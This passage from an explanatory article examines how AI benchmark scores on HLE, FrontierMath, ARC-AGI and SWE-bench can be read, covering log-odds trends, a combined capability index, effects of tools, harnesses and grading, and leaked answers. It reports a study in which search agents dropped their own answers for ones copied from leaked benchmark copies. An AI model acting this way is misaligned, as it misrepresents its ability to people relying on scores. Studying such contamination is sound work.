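| Model | Date | Score | Log-odds | Monthly gain in points | Monthly gain in log-odds |
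|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 8.0% | −2.44 | | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 25.3% | −1.08 | 2.3 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 38.3% | −0.48 | 3.8 | 0.18 |

Progress seems to speed up by about two thirds when measured in points but is steady in log-odds, as the S-curve predicts if ability grows at a constant rate. The result does not depend on Gemini 3 Pro's exact score. A score of 37.5% would give log-odds of −0.51 and monthly gains of 3.6 points and 0.17 in log-odds.

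Three scores are too few to establish a constant rate, though. Allowing for the margins of error, the second monthly gain could be from about 0.14 to 0.21, so the close match is partly luck. The choice of models matters even more. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro, which falls between o1 and GPT-5 and scored 21.6% in March 2025, makes the monthly gain about 0.35 up to March and only 0.05 from then until August. Some of the early jump may come from the screen, which included o1 but not Gemini 2.5 Pro.

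The steady rate also fails to predict later scores. If log-odds had kept rising by 0.18 a month, HLE's frontier score would have reached about 81% by October 2026 and 84% by November. The best scores were 61.4% in Artificial Analysis' October table and 54.8% in Scale's November table. Log-odds have therefore risen by about 0.09 a month since Gemini 3 Pro using Artificial Analysis' figure, or 0.06 using Scale's, which is half or a third of the earlier rate. The score has also gained fewer points a month, even though it is near the middle of the curve, where it should rise fastest.

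Errors in the answer key could explain part of the slowdown, because they keep the highest achievable score below 100%, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. If the true ceiling were 85%, for example, and the scores were rescaled to match, the monthly gain would still fall from about 0.19 to 0.10. The remaining questions may also be unusually hard, or developers may have put less effort into the kinds of knowledge that HLE tests.

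The frontier score on FrontierMath Tier 4 has not risen at a steady rate either. In log-odds, it rose by about 0.32 a month from July 2025 to January 2026, by 0.18 a month from then until May, and by 0.57 a month on the corrected questions between June and September. The last figure is very uncertain, because small changes near 100% are as hard to interpret as those near zero. With 41 private problems, going from 39 correct answers to 40 adds 0.7 to the log-odds, as much as HLE gained in four months at its early rate.

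### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark can measure progress well only while scores are near the middle of its curve, a period that often lasts a year or two. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) got around this by using the logistic formula above to combine many benchmarks, giving each model one ability and each benchmark one difficulty and one slope.

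The method works because many models have taken more than one benchmark. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and model X scores 90% on the easy one and 10% on the hard one. X's ability is then 2.2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 2.2 below the hard one's, so the benchmarks are 4.4 units apart. Model Y has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 50%, so its ability must equal that benchmark's difficulty, 2.2 units above X. The method therefore predicts that Y would score about 99% on the easy benchmark.

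Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores. The benchmarks included GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath but not HLE. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because these would have been poorly connected to the rest. They then used a computer to find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the actual scores. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so they set both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, o1 2.28 and GPT-5 2.65.

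Epoch AI publishes an updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on 41 benchmarks. Google DeepMind paid for the original paper and two of its researchers are co-authors, but Epoch owns the index. The ECI uses more convenient numbers than the paper. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and says a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

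A difference of about three points on the index can go with more than double the score on a single benchmark. In the data behind Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, GPT-5 nano has an index of 138.8 and scored 8% on FrontierMath, while GPT-5 mini has 142.0 and scored 19%. But near 0% or 100%, models with very different index values get almost the same score.

The S-curve is a convenient assumption that the data do not prove. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops abruptly at 0% and 100%, and it predicted scores about equally well. Either shape explains why a benchmark is uninformative at first, then shows quickly rising scores, then stops being useful. The two shapes differ in how gradual the changes between these stages are, so log-odds are least reliable for scores near 0% or 100%.

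### What the combined scale shows about the pace of progress

The calculation doesn't use the models' release dates or training compute. Even so, Ho and colleagues found that the best models' abilities rose almost linearly over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. When they repeated the analysis 100 times with random groups of benchmarks left out, the median rate was 0.54.

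Steady progress at this rate is enough to produce a sudden climb in scores. On a benchmark with a slope of 4, a gain of 0.55 units a year adds 2.2 to the log-odds each year. A frontier score that starts at about 1% would reach 10% after one year, 50% after two, 90% after three and 99% after four. Someone who saw only the middle two years would see an 80-point rise, although the models improved at the same rate throughout. HLE's early log-odds gain of 0.18 a month, or about 2.1 a year, is close to this rate.

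The pace may not have been constant, however. When Ho and colleagues allowed the trend line to bend once, the best fit had ability rising by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69, almost twice as fast, after that. They think the spread of reasoning models such as o1 helps explain why progress over the following year beat the earlier trend, although those models appeared several months after the estimated bend.

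Ho and colleagues' evidence for a speed-up in 2024 is fairly weak. When they tested their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average. The increase in the real data was 1.95-fold, just under the twofold threshold they had set for counting a change as an acceleration. A speed-up in 2024 is still plausible, and the researchers note that separate work on the length of tasks that models can complete points to the same year. Their data end in late 2025, so they can't be used to tell whether HLE's slower gains since then reflect slower progress overall.

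Developers may also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which would make the measured rate of progress too high. Ho and colleagues compared ability estimates from benchmarks that developers report with estimates from benchmarks they don't. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or about two months of progress at the recent rate. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps about as large, so the difference could be due to chance. The test would detect a model that did well only on the reported benchmarks, but not a general bias shared by both groups.

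A single number also hides differences between kinds of ability. Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Models and people differ even more. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, another LessWrong post, points out that most people get nearly everything right on certain visual and abstract puzzles and do little better than chance on questions like GPQA's, while many models do the reverse. The post uses four scales because no single scale can rank people and models correctly on both.

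The scale is least reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks. If every model scores near zero, the scores show that the benchmark is hard but give little indication of how hard. Ho and colleagues suspected that their method overestimated the difficulty of such benchmarks. In December 2025 they estimated that the hardest ones, including FrontierMath's Tier 4, were well beyond the best models of the time. Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated nine months later, though on a corrected set of questions.

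## How computation, tools and test setup change a score

A tester can change a model's score by tens of points without changing the model. Letting the model reason for longer, search the web, run code or try a question several times will often raise its score, so one model can have several correct scores. Someone who compares a score from a setup that allows many of these aids with one from a setup that allows few can mistake the difference for progress.

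### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and every token they write takes computing time. HLE's organisers sorted several models' answers by length, and *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports that accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of tokens up to 2¹⁴ (16,384), then fell. While accuracy is rising this way, each equal gain takes about twice as many extra tokens as the one before. If going from 1,000 tokens to 2,000 adds two points, the next two points take another 2,000 tokens, and the two after that another 4,000.

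The paper concludes from the fall that a larger reasoning budget is not always better. That may be true, but the organisers sorted the models' answers by length instead of giving the models different budgets for the same question. Models tend to write more when a question is hard, so the longest answers may be less accurate only because they belong to the hardest questions. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that publishes puzzle benchmarks, describes a similar pattern in OpenAI's o3, whose quick answers were right more often and whose wrong answers used more tokens.

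A cleaner test keeps the questions fixed and varies the amount of computation. ARC Prize did this in December 2024 with a preview version of o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few example grids of coloured squares. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, the preview scored 75.7% under a $10,000 cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. That increase is about 7.4 doublings, so each doubling added about 1.6 points on average.

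Extra reasoning can also add almost nothing. Artificial Analysis measured Claude Fable 5.1 at 59.1% on HLE at maximum effort and 58.7% at the "xhigh" setting. Small gaps can still decide which model ranks first. The blogger thezvi notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' combined index at maximum effort but tied with its rivals at 62 when set to xhigh.

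### Search and code

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on HLE with and without tools. According to an online copy of Anthropic's results, the model scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% when it could search the web, open pages and run code. DeepSeek also tested its V4-Pro-0813 both ways. The model scored 42.7% without tools and 60.0% with them, according to DeepSeek documentation quoted on LLM Reference's comparison page, *HLE With Tools*.

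Tools added 7.9 points for Mythos Preview and 17.3 for DeepSeek's model, which cut Mythos Preview's lead from 14.1 points to 4.7. The gains are also far apart in log-odds, at 0.33 and 0.70, so the S-curve doesn't explain the difference. Search may have given the weaker model facts that the stronger one had already learned. DeepSeek may also have supplied better tools, but it doesn't describe them.

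A model tested with tools may also use more computation. In Anthropic's with-tools setup, software condensed the conversation every 50,000 tokens so the model could work for up to 3 million tokens in total. Some of the 7.9 points may come from this extra computation. LLM Reference lists another HLE run with the same kinds of tools and the same judge, but a limit of 1 million tokens.

Secondary sources often omit these details. The comparison site LLM Stats lists Mythos Preview's 64.7% HLE score without them. It also gives 58.4% for Meta's Muse Spark, while There's An AI For That gives 42.8% for the same model. Tools or a heavier reasoning mode could produce a gap of about that size (15.6 points). Zoom complains that tables also put scores on all of HLE next to scores on only its text-only questions.

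Claude Opus 4.6 has two HLE scores that are even further apart. In the model's system card, Anthropic (2026) reports 53.0% with tools. LayerLens, a company that sells evaluations, reports 18.6% in *Claude Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam*. Tools alone are unlikely to explain the 34-point gap. LayerLens' figure is also lower than the 25.8% that the Center for AI Safety measured for the previous version, Opus 4.5, without tools. LayerLens may have run the model with little or no reasoning, or with a tight limit on its output.

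A developer can also report only one of the two scores, with tools or without. The launch table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives HLE scores only with tools, 57.2% for Astra and 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. Neither is directly comparable to a no-tools score from Scale's table.

### Several attempts and several copies

Testers usually give credit only if a model's first answer is right, a measure they call pass@1. Pass@*k* gives credit if at least one of *k* answers is right. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a question on each independent attempt, then

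pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model with a 10% chance of solving each question would score 57% at pass@8, which counts a question as solved if any of eight attempts is correct. Real models gain far less because they tend to succeed on the same questions each time. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 20% on FrontierMath with eight attempts, according to the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. OpenAI's lower published score for the model was 10% or less. On the old Tier 4 set, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but only eight different problems in total. With an equal chance on every problem, the total would have been about 11.

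A pass@*k* score overstates a model's ability unless someone can tell which of the *k* answers is right. Requiring every answer to be right can understate it. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, arranged in families of four related prompts. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. They scored 100% when one correct answer in a family was enough for credit, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer every prompt in the family correctly. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

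Some products make several attempts internally and submit one answer. For example, xAI's Grok 4 Heavy runs several copies of Grok 4 in parallel and combines their work. The website There's An AI For That labels Grok 4 Heavy's 44.4% on HLE as pass@1, which is correct for the whole system but doesn't show that the system made several attempts internally.

The simplest way to combine answers is to take a vote, which helps more when the copies make different mistakes. Suppose each of nine copies gives the right answer 40% of the time. If the wrong answers are all different, the right one wins whenever at least two copies give it, which happens 93% of the time. If the copies all make the same mistake, the right answer needs five votes and wins only 27% of the time. Voting therefore helps more on questions with many possible wrong answers, such as FrontierMath's, than on questions with one tempting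 mistake.

### Grading and failed runs

The model that judges the answers is also part of the test setup. HLE's organisers used o3-mini, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge Mythos Preview's answers, and Artificial Analysis has its own judging prompt for HLE. Measuring the effect on scores would require judging the same answers all three ways.

Even a small rate of grading errors matters when scores are low. Suppose that a judge wrongly accepts 2% of wrong answers and rejects 2% of right ones. A model that truly solves 5% of the questions would then score 6.8%, because it has so many wrong answers for the judge to accept. A model that solves 60% would score 59.6%. Switching to a stricter judge could therefore remove a good part of an early, low score while barely changing a later, higher one.

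Automatic grading programs can also make mistakes. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a fault in how its grader handled one Tier 4 problem. After regrading the stored answers, it credited GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at three effort settings with solving the problem. This raised each score by 2.1 percentage points, since the set has 48 problems.

Testers also have to decide what to do when a model returns no answer. When ARC Prize ran the released version of o3 on ARC-AGI-1 at high effort, o3 answered only 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. Counting the missing answers as wrong would give a score of 30%. ARC Prize left the run off its leaderboard because o3 had returned too few answers, and noted that the puzzles it did answer seemed to be easier. At medium effort o3 answered 93 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong.

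### o3 and o3-mini on FrontierMath

A well-known dispute over a benchmark score began in December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said on a livestream that o3 scored over 25% on FrontierMath "in aggressive test-time compute settings" (BusinessGhana). OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Two days later Epoch published its own measurement, which *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) puts at about 10%.

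Luck cannot explain the gap. On OpenAI's 180 problems and Epoch's 290, scores of 25% and 10% are about four standard errors apart.

Of the explanations that Epoch suggested (a stronger scaffold, more computation or a different set of problems), the problems alone are not enough. A score of 10% on 290 problems means that o3 solved about 29. Even if all 29 were among OpenAI's 180, they would amount to only 16% of that set. Epoch had also taken ten problems out of the private set to make them public. Supposing that they too were among the 180 and that o3 could solve them all, its score would still be only 22%. (This assumes that Epoch kept all of the 180 in its later set.)

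OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was also a different model from the preview ARC Prize had tested in December. The released version could interpret images, OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products, and the preview's level of computation was no longer available. The released model scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at low effort and 53% at medium, compared with the preview's 76% and 88%. This comparison probably overstates the loss of general ability, because OpenAI said it had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but had not trained the released model on it directly. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI also said the company had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*).

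However, the test setup may explain most of the gap without a change of model. OpenAI's December results included a second, lower score for o3, which Gülen says matched the 10% Epoch measured four months later, but news coverage repeated the higher score. If both December scores came from the same model, as they appear to, the test setup alone raised its score by about 15 points.

The case of o3-mini is similar. OpenAI reported that at high effort, with a Python tool, o3-mini solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt. Epoch measured 11%. Epoch's setup also lets models run Python, so access to the tool cannot explain the whole gap. Differences between the question sets again cannot explain it either. Even if all 32 problems that o3-mini solved in Epoch's set of 290 were among the earlier 180, it would have scored at most 18% on that earlier set, or 23% if it also solved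 the ten public problems.

Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, discussed both cases in a comment on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. He wrote that Epoch didn't know what the higher scores meant, and that they could reflect some combination of extreme computation, tools, scaffolding and majority voting. He was fairly sure the public couldn't get that performance from the models. But he had read the extremely long reasoning from o3-mini's high-scoring run, and he thought the model did a good job of catching its own errors and going back until it found a solution it was confident in.

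His description is good evidence that longer reasoning helped. The scores by difficulty also fit this explanation. In OpenAI's test, o3-mini solved over 28% of the hardest problems, close to its overall score. Epoch tested it at medium effort and found that it did much better on the easiest tier than on the other two. Longer reasoning could explain this difference if it helps most on problems that a quick attempt cannot solve. But the two tests used different problems, and OpenAI had access to most of FrontierMath's problems and solutions, which makes the difference harder to interpret.

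The evidence rules out luck and the choice of problems as full explanations, and makes heavy computation a likely cause. It doesn't show how much of the gap came from computation and how much from the scaffold, how many attempts lay behind each answer, or whether the o3-mini that OpenAI tested was exactly the model it sold. The two scores could both be correct. OpenAI got 25% from o3 in December 2024 at great expense, but the 10% was a much better guide to what a customer could get in April 2025.

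### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

A much larger gap appeared on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026, and this time one tester ran both setups and published the results. In ARC-AGI-3, the model plays unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions instead of answering expert questions. Its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses, or scaffolds. The Standard harness is the same for every developer, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, the text a model can draw on at a given moment. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can continue it.

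| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Going from low to maximum effort added 45 points with the Standard harness and less than one point with the Provider Adapter, so the effect of computation depends on the rest of the setup. The higher-scoring runs also cost less, unlike in the o3 case. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

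OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the likely reason in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol was doing badly. ARC Prize's harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

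OpenAI argued that these settings match the way people use its products. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without any provider's special settings keeps comparisons fair, as The Decoder reported. The Standard harness is better for comparing developers, while the Provider Adapter better shows what Astra can do in a product built around it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels.

Many readers saw a comparison that mixed the two harnesses. OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%. A footnote said that Astra had used OpenAI's harness, while Sol's score came from the Standard one. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had repeated this comparison, and gives the like-for-like scores as 62.7% and 7.8%. That is still a gain of 55 points, compared with 92 in the launch table.

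### Choosing which result to publish

Developers also choose which runs to report. OpenAI notes that its published scores are "the maximum at any effort". Taking the best of several results raises the score a little even when the settings are equally good, because the highest result usually benefits from some luck. Astra's six Provider Adapter scores average 98.3%, while the one in OpenAI's announcement was 99.9%.

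The published figure can change at the last minute. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared a draft of the announcement with archived copies of the page. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was 98.6% in the draft and 99.9% in the published version. ARC Prize's table lists these as Astra's scores at maximum and high effort, respectively, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the higher-scoring setting.

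OpenAI lowered Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 from 87.8% to 78%, then raised it to 83%, while Astra's score stayed at 97.6%. Claude's three scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers on 41 private problems. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the scaffold and the run. On a set this small, a difference of a few correct answers is enough to make a rival look clearly worse.

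OpenAI made another change with a clearer cause, raising Sol's reported score on its own version of ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, from 5.5% to 11.5%. It later said it was looking into restoring the lower figure because the higher one came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy.

### What must match before joining two scores

A line through two scores shows improvement in the models only if the testers kept the rest of the measurement the same, or nearly so. Anyone drawing such a line should check the following conditions:

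- The question set must be the same version and the same part of it, such as all of HLE or only its text questions.
- Both models must have the same status. A developer's preview can differ from the product that later carries its name.
- Reasoning effort must be comparable, along with any limits on tokens, time or money.
- The tools must match, including whether the model can search the web.
- The scaffold must give similar prompts and keep the same kinds of information between steps.
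- The number of attempts must match, and so must the way the system combines them, including any that it makes internally.
- The judge must apply the same rules about what counts as a correct answer.
- Testers must treat errors, timeouts and refusals in the same way.
- Both scores must come from the same kind of selection, for example a single planned run or the best of several.

In a chart of the best result anyone has obtained by any means, some of these conditions can differ between results, as long as the question set stays the same. A rise in the chart then reflects the combined effect of changes in models, scaffolds and spending.

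A model tested under two setups can help compare scores from those setups, but the difference between its own two scores is a poor correction for other models. For example, adding Mythos Preview's 7.9-point gain from tools to DeepSeek's no-tools score would predict 50.6% with tools, but DeepSeek reported 60.0%.

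## Leaked questions and answers

A model's score can also rise through contamination, which is exposure to a benchmark's questions or answers, either in training or while the model searches the web during the test. Benchmarks that anyone can download, such as HLE and GPQA, are the most vulnerable. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* lists GPT-5 and other models released after HLE separately from the launch models, because the developers of the later models had access to the questions. The leaks that researchers have measured on HLE during web searches raise scores by a point or two at most, far too little to explain a 30-point rise. Leaks in training are much harder to measure.

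### How a benchmark reaches a model

Benchmark questions and answers leak most directly through training data. Developers train language models on web text, which can include copies of a benchmark, papers that quote it and forum threads that discuss it. A model that has memorised an answer earns the point without being able to solve the problem, and would probably fail if someone changed a number in the question.

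Older benchmarks have had more time to spread online. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes a web search for 513 questions from MMLU, an older academic test. The correct answer appeared in the search results for 25.3% of them, though a short answer can appear there by coincidence. For 13.8% of the questions, the results contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. These figures show how much of MMLU is online, but they don't show that any model learned it.

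Benchmark authors often add a unique piece of text, called a "canary string", to their files so that developers can find the benchmark in their training data and remove it. This works only if every copy keeps the string. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) found that third parties had removed it from copies of HLE and GPQA.

A developer can also train a model on questions that resemble the benchmark's, for example by paying chemists to write thousands of problems in the style of GPQA. The model then learns to solve new problems of that kind, but it may be no better at planning an experiment. OpenAI trained its preview of o3 on much of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, and the model may have gained some of its high score on those puzzles in this way.

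Developers can inflate a score without training on any of the questions by testing several versions of a model and releasing the one that scores highest. That version's lead is partly luck. Suppose that ten versions each have a true score of 50% and that their errors are independent. On average, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on a benchmark of 2,500 questions and about 11 points too high on one of 50. In practice the inflation would be smaller, because versions of the same model tend to get the same questions right, but small benchmarks would still be more exposed to it.

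The last route is open only to models with web access, which can find the answers online during the test. Searching for a relevant fact is a useful skill that a tester may well want to measure, but copying the official answer from a page that reproduces the benchmark is no more useful than memorising it.

### Answers found during the test

HLE's organisers removed searchable questions before they finalised the set in April 2025. According to Scale Labs, they looked for these with search versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and Perplexity's Sonar models, and replaced some with questions from a backup pool. This could catch only what search tools could find in early 2025. It also could not protect against copies of HLE itself, which began to spread once the questions were public.

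Han and colleagues at Scale AI looked for those copies in May and June 2025. They gave three of Perplexity's search agents the questions from HLE, GPQA and SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and logged every page the agents retrieved. They then checked the addresses for copies of the benchmarks on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets and models. HLE's organisers require users to request access to the official copy there, but people with access had uploaded open copies that included the answers.

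| Agent | HLE | SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 3.36% | 1.20% | 2.34% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 3.44% | 1.11% | 1.90% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3.36% | 0.99% | 4.15% |

The percentages are the share of questions for which the agent retrieved such a copy. In some logs, the agent worked out its own answer, noticed that the dataset gave a different one, and switched to that one.

On HLE, Sonar Pro's accuracy was over 10 points higher on the contaminated questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research's was 20 points higher. Those questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues retested the agents on them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15 points, which is good evidence that the agents had been copying answers.

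A loss of 15 points on 3.4% of the questions lowers the whole HLE score by only about half a point. Even if every contaminated question had gone from wrong to right, the score would have risen by at most 3.4 points. Han and colleagues point out that a gain this small could still decide a ranking, since o3 led o4-mini by only 2.2 points. But web search roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's HLE score, and most of that gain remained when they blocked Hugging Face. Leaks at this rate also couldn't account for the 8 points that tools added for Claude Mythos Preview or the 17 they added for DeepSeek's V4-Pro-0813.

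The true leak rate could be higher, because the check covered only the addresses of pages on Hugging Face. It flagged a copy of HLE if the address contained the letters "hle", so it would have missed copies under other names or on other sites, such as personal blogs. It could also have flagged unrelated datasets, since words such as "athletes" contain the same letters. In another test, Han and colleagues limited the agents to pages from before each benchmark's release, and scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell below their normal level. If Perplexity's date filter worked properly, pages published after the release had been raising the scores. Those pages could include copied answers on other sites, but also legitimate new information.

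GPQA scores hardly changed in any of these tests, with or without search. Even without leaked answers, the agents could answer most of the questions they got right, so leaks could raise their scores only slightly.

The leak rate also depends on the search tool. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page in 2025, perhaps because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews. But *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini Deep Research visited a page with both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions from MedQA, an older set of medical exam questions. Exam-preparation sites and forums have been copying such questions for years.

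Wang and colleagues mainly tested Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, on six medical benchmarks. They distinguish three kinds of leak. In the mildest, the search results include an address from a site that hosts datasets or exam questions. In the second, the agent opens a page that contains the question's wording or source but not the answer. In the most serious, it opens a page with both the question and the answer. This kind affected about 24% of questions on MedMCQA, another old medical benchmark, but only three of the 149 medical questions they took from HLE.

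Wang and colleagues report that leaks inflated scores by up to 4%, with HLE as the worst case. This figure may be unreliable. It appears to be the gap between the agent's overall score on the 149 questions, 24.8%, and its score on the 77 without any kind of leak, 20.8%. Three leaked answers can add at most two points, so the rest would have to come from the milder leaks or from a difference in difficulty between the questions with leaks and those without. Wang and colleagues assume the two groups were equally hard, but this is doubtful because the agent did four or five points worse on the questions with leaks in MedQA and MedMCQA. On HLE, the difference between the two groups is also small enough to be due to chance.

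None of this affects HLE scores measured without tools, which make up most of the record of how scores have risen. For those scores, the concern is that models may have seen the questions or answers in training.

### Memorised fixes in SWE-bench Verified

The most detailed public evidence of leaks in training comes from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a bug or missing feature and the code from before a human programmer dealt with it. The model's change to the code must pass tests that it cannot see. OpenAI helped create the benchmark in 2024 by having software engineers remove faulty tasks from an earlier set.

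In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Often the hidden tests required a detail that the task description did not mention, such as a particular function name, so a correct solution without that detail would fail.

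These faults made the leaks visible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from the description alone. The tests for one of them required a new setting called "edit_only" in Django, a popular framework for building websites. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a note that Django might have added such a setting around version 4.1, which was correct. Some of the 31 successes may have been lucky guesses, but if recalled details like this explain them all, they added 6.2 points to GPT-5.2's score, about as much as the frontier score had gained in half a year.

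OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task, for up to 15 turns, and looked for details that they could not have learned from the conversation. Each of the three reproduced the original fix, or something very close to it, for at least one task. Gemini recalled the problem and the exact fix for one task when given only its identification number. GPT-5 could see the official solutions while asking, so it could have revealed some of their details, but a second model checked the strongest cases for this and OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

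The audit shows that tasks have leaked into training data at several laboratories and that these leaks can help models on at least some tasks. OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks that each model could recall, so nobody can subtract the effect from the scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

HLE is less exposed than SWE-bench in one respect. Its contributors wrote their questions for the exam, so most leaks of the questions themselves could begin only after its release. The SWE-bench fixes were already part of widely used public code when that benchmark came out, so a model could learn them without seeing the benchmark. Models also can't have memorised all of HLE's public questions, or they would score close to 100%. Claude 4 Sonnet came out after the questions were public and scored 7.8%.

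Public questions don't always have a detectable effect on scores. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether contamination had inflated frontier models' scores on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and found no clear evidence that it had.

### Comparing public and held-out questions

Benchmark creators can test for leaks by withholding some questions from model developers. If a model scores much higher on the public questions than on an equally hard held-out set, it has probably benefited from exposure to the public ones. Scale AI did something similar with GSM1k, a set of new school arithmetic problems written to match an older public set. According to Han and colleagues, GSM1k produced evidence of contamination in a wide range of model families.

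The comparison has two sampling errors, one for each set of questions. If the model scores *p₁* on *n₁* public questions and *p₂* on *n₂* held-out ones, the standard error of the difference is

√( *p₁*(1−*p₁*)/*n₁* + *p₂*(1−*p₂*)/*n₂* )

The top score in Scale's November table is 54.8% on HLE's 2,500 public questions. If the same model had scored 48% on 500 private questions, the gap would be 6.8 points, with a standard error of about 2.4 points and a 95% margin of 4.8 points. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. With only 100 private questions, the margin would be 10 points, and the same gap could easily be luck. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the smaller set, so adding public questions would hardly reduce it.

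Harder private questions can also produce a statistically clear gap between public and private scores. One way to check for this is to run a model that predates the benchmark on both sets. GPT-4o, for example, could not have trained on HLE, so any gap in its scores must come from differences between the questions or from chance. But GPT-4o scores so close to zero on HLE that it would be a poor test, and o1 would be only slightly better.

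The test also cannot detect training on similar questions, because that raises a model's score on both sets and leaves no gap between them. This is reasonable if the aim is to catch memorised answers, since the model can solve new questions of that type. But the absence of a gap does not show that the model's ability extends beyond the benchmark's style of question.

HLE's organisers kept a private set for this purpose, and describe it as equal to the public one in quality and difficulty. However, Scale Labs still stated on its results page in November 2026 that it did not report any scores on the private set. In September 2026 the organisers also moved some of the harder private questions into HLE-Rolling, a revised version of the exam, to replace easy questions. If they picked the hardest, the remaining private questions may now be easier than the original public set, which would hide some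 of the effect of any leak.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

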